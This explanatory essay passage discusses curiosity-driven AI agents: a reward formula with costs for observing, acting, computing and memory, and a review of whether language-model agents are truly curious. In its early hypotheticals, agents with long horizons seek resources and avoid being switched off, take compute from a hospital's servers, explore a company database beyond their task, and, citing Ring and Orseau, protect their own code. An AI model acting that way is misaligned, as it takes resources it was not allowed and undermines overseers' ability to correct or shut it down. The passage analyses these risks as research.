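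Suppose an agent must give up 50 units of learning progress to get a new sensor, which then raises its progress from 10 to 12 units a day. If the agent expects to run for 20 days, it would gain only 40 units and shouldn't get the sensor. If it expects to run for 1,000 days, it comes out 1,950 units ahead. Agents that plan further ahead therefore have more reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.

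The agenda's penalty for computation, mentioned earlier, is one of four costs that limit this pressure. With r(t) as the reward for learning progress, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) · [r(t) − λ_O C_O(t) − λ_E C_E(t) − λ_C C_C(t) − λ_M C_M(t)],

where γ discounts later rewards. The four costs C are for observing, acting, computing and storing memories, and each λ sets how heavily a cost counts. The agenda predicts that an agent will improve its connections to the world until the cost of further improvement exceeds the benefit. Under ideal conditions, with a finite environment and favourable costs, it conjectures that the agent would remove almost every limit. An agent that never invested despite clear gains, or always overinvested, would count as evidence against the prediction. The agenda proposes experiments but reports no results.

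These penalties limit how much the agent uses, but they don't depend on whose resources it takes. The penalty for computing time is the same on a hospital's servers as on idle ones, unless the designer adds a further penalty for using the hospital's.

An external reward can outweigh curiosity. Suppose a software agent can delay a repair to explore a company's database, earning 30 units of intrinsic reward but losing 10 units of external reward. If the intrinsic reward is multiplied by a scaling factor η of 1, the agent explores. If η is 0.1, the intrinsic reward counts for only 3 units, so the agent does the repair without delay. But an external reward has risks too. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change, and argued that under reasonable conditions, such a reinforcement learner would behave as if its only goal were to protect its code.

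A direct limit on experiments, such as denying the agent access to the database, works whatever the value of η, provided that the agent cannot get around it. The designer still has to anticipate which experiments would be harmful, and this becomes harder as the agent grows more capable.

### Do language-model agents have this drive?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), a position paper co-authored by Schmidhuber, argues that current language-model agents explore randomly rather than curiously, although using tools to run experiments or search the web can make them look curious. Suppose an agent has four equally likely hypotheses about a new material. An agent that explores randomly may run an experiment for which all four predict the same result, whereas a curious one would choose an experiment for which two predict one result and two predict another, because the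 outcome would rule out half the hypotheses and so provide 1 bit of information.

The paper lists four requirements for curiosity and suggests a test for each.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to an action | Compare the prediction with what happens |
| Improve these predictions from current observations | Check that errors on new cases fall more than for an agent without the observations |
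| Choose actions for what they will teach | Offer actions of similar value to the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, but not once its curiosity signal has been removed |
| Keep the improvement | Clear the agent's context. Its predictions should stay accurate unless its stored memory is deleted too |

In open-ended settings, a fifth requirement is that the agent decide for itself what to investigate.

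Many systems that researchers describe as curious or exploratory fail at least one of these. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method for language models, rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability, which measures the variety of its output, not its knowledge of the world. Voyager, an agent that stores skills that worked in a library, never scores its predictions, so it cannot choose actions to improve them. AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist have produced impressive results, but people set the problems they work on. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite work by Engländer and others, who found that agents discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

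Three other systems come much closer. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery measures a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to decide what to test next. None fully meets the fifth requirement. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it chooses its own questions, though people supply the datasets.

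The main counterargument is that language models learn in context, so an agent's predictions can improve as it reads the results of its actions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but reply that the agent still chooses actions to complete its task, not to improve its predictions, and loses the improvement when the observations leave its context. The point about losing the improvement is weaker for agents that save notes and read them later. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that stored memory could meet the fourth requirement, but expect it to reach a limit because the agent must read its notes back into a context of limited size to use them.

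The paper's headline claim is also stronger than its own standard of evidence allows. The paper says that when the relevant calculation may take place inside a network, we can conclude only that nobody has shown the system to be curious, not that it lacks curiosity. The third test is hard to apply to such systems because experimenters can remove a curiosity signal only if they can find it. The evidence therefore shows that most current agents have no explicit reward for learning about their environment, but it doesn't rule out that training has produced a similar tendency.

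Such an agent may still seek information, memory and computing time because they help it finish a task. Experimenters could tell this apart from curiosity by offering the agent something to learn that is irrelevant to the task and seeing whether it gives up any external reward to learn it.
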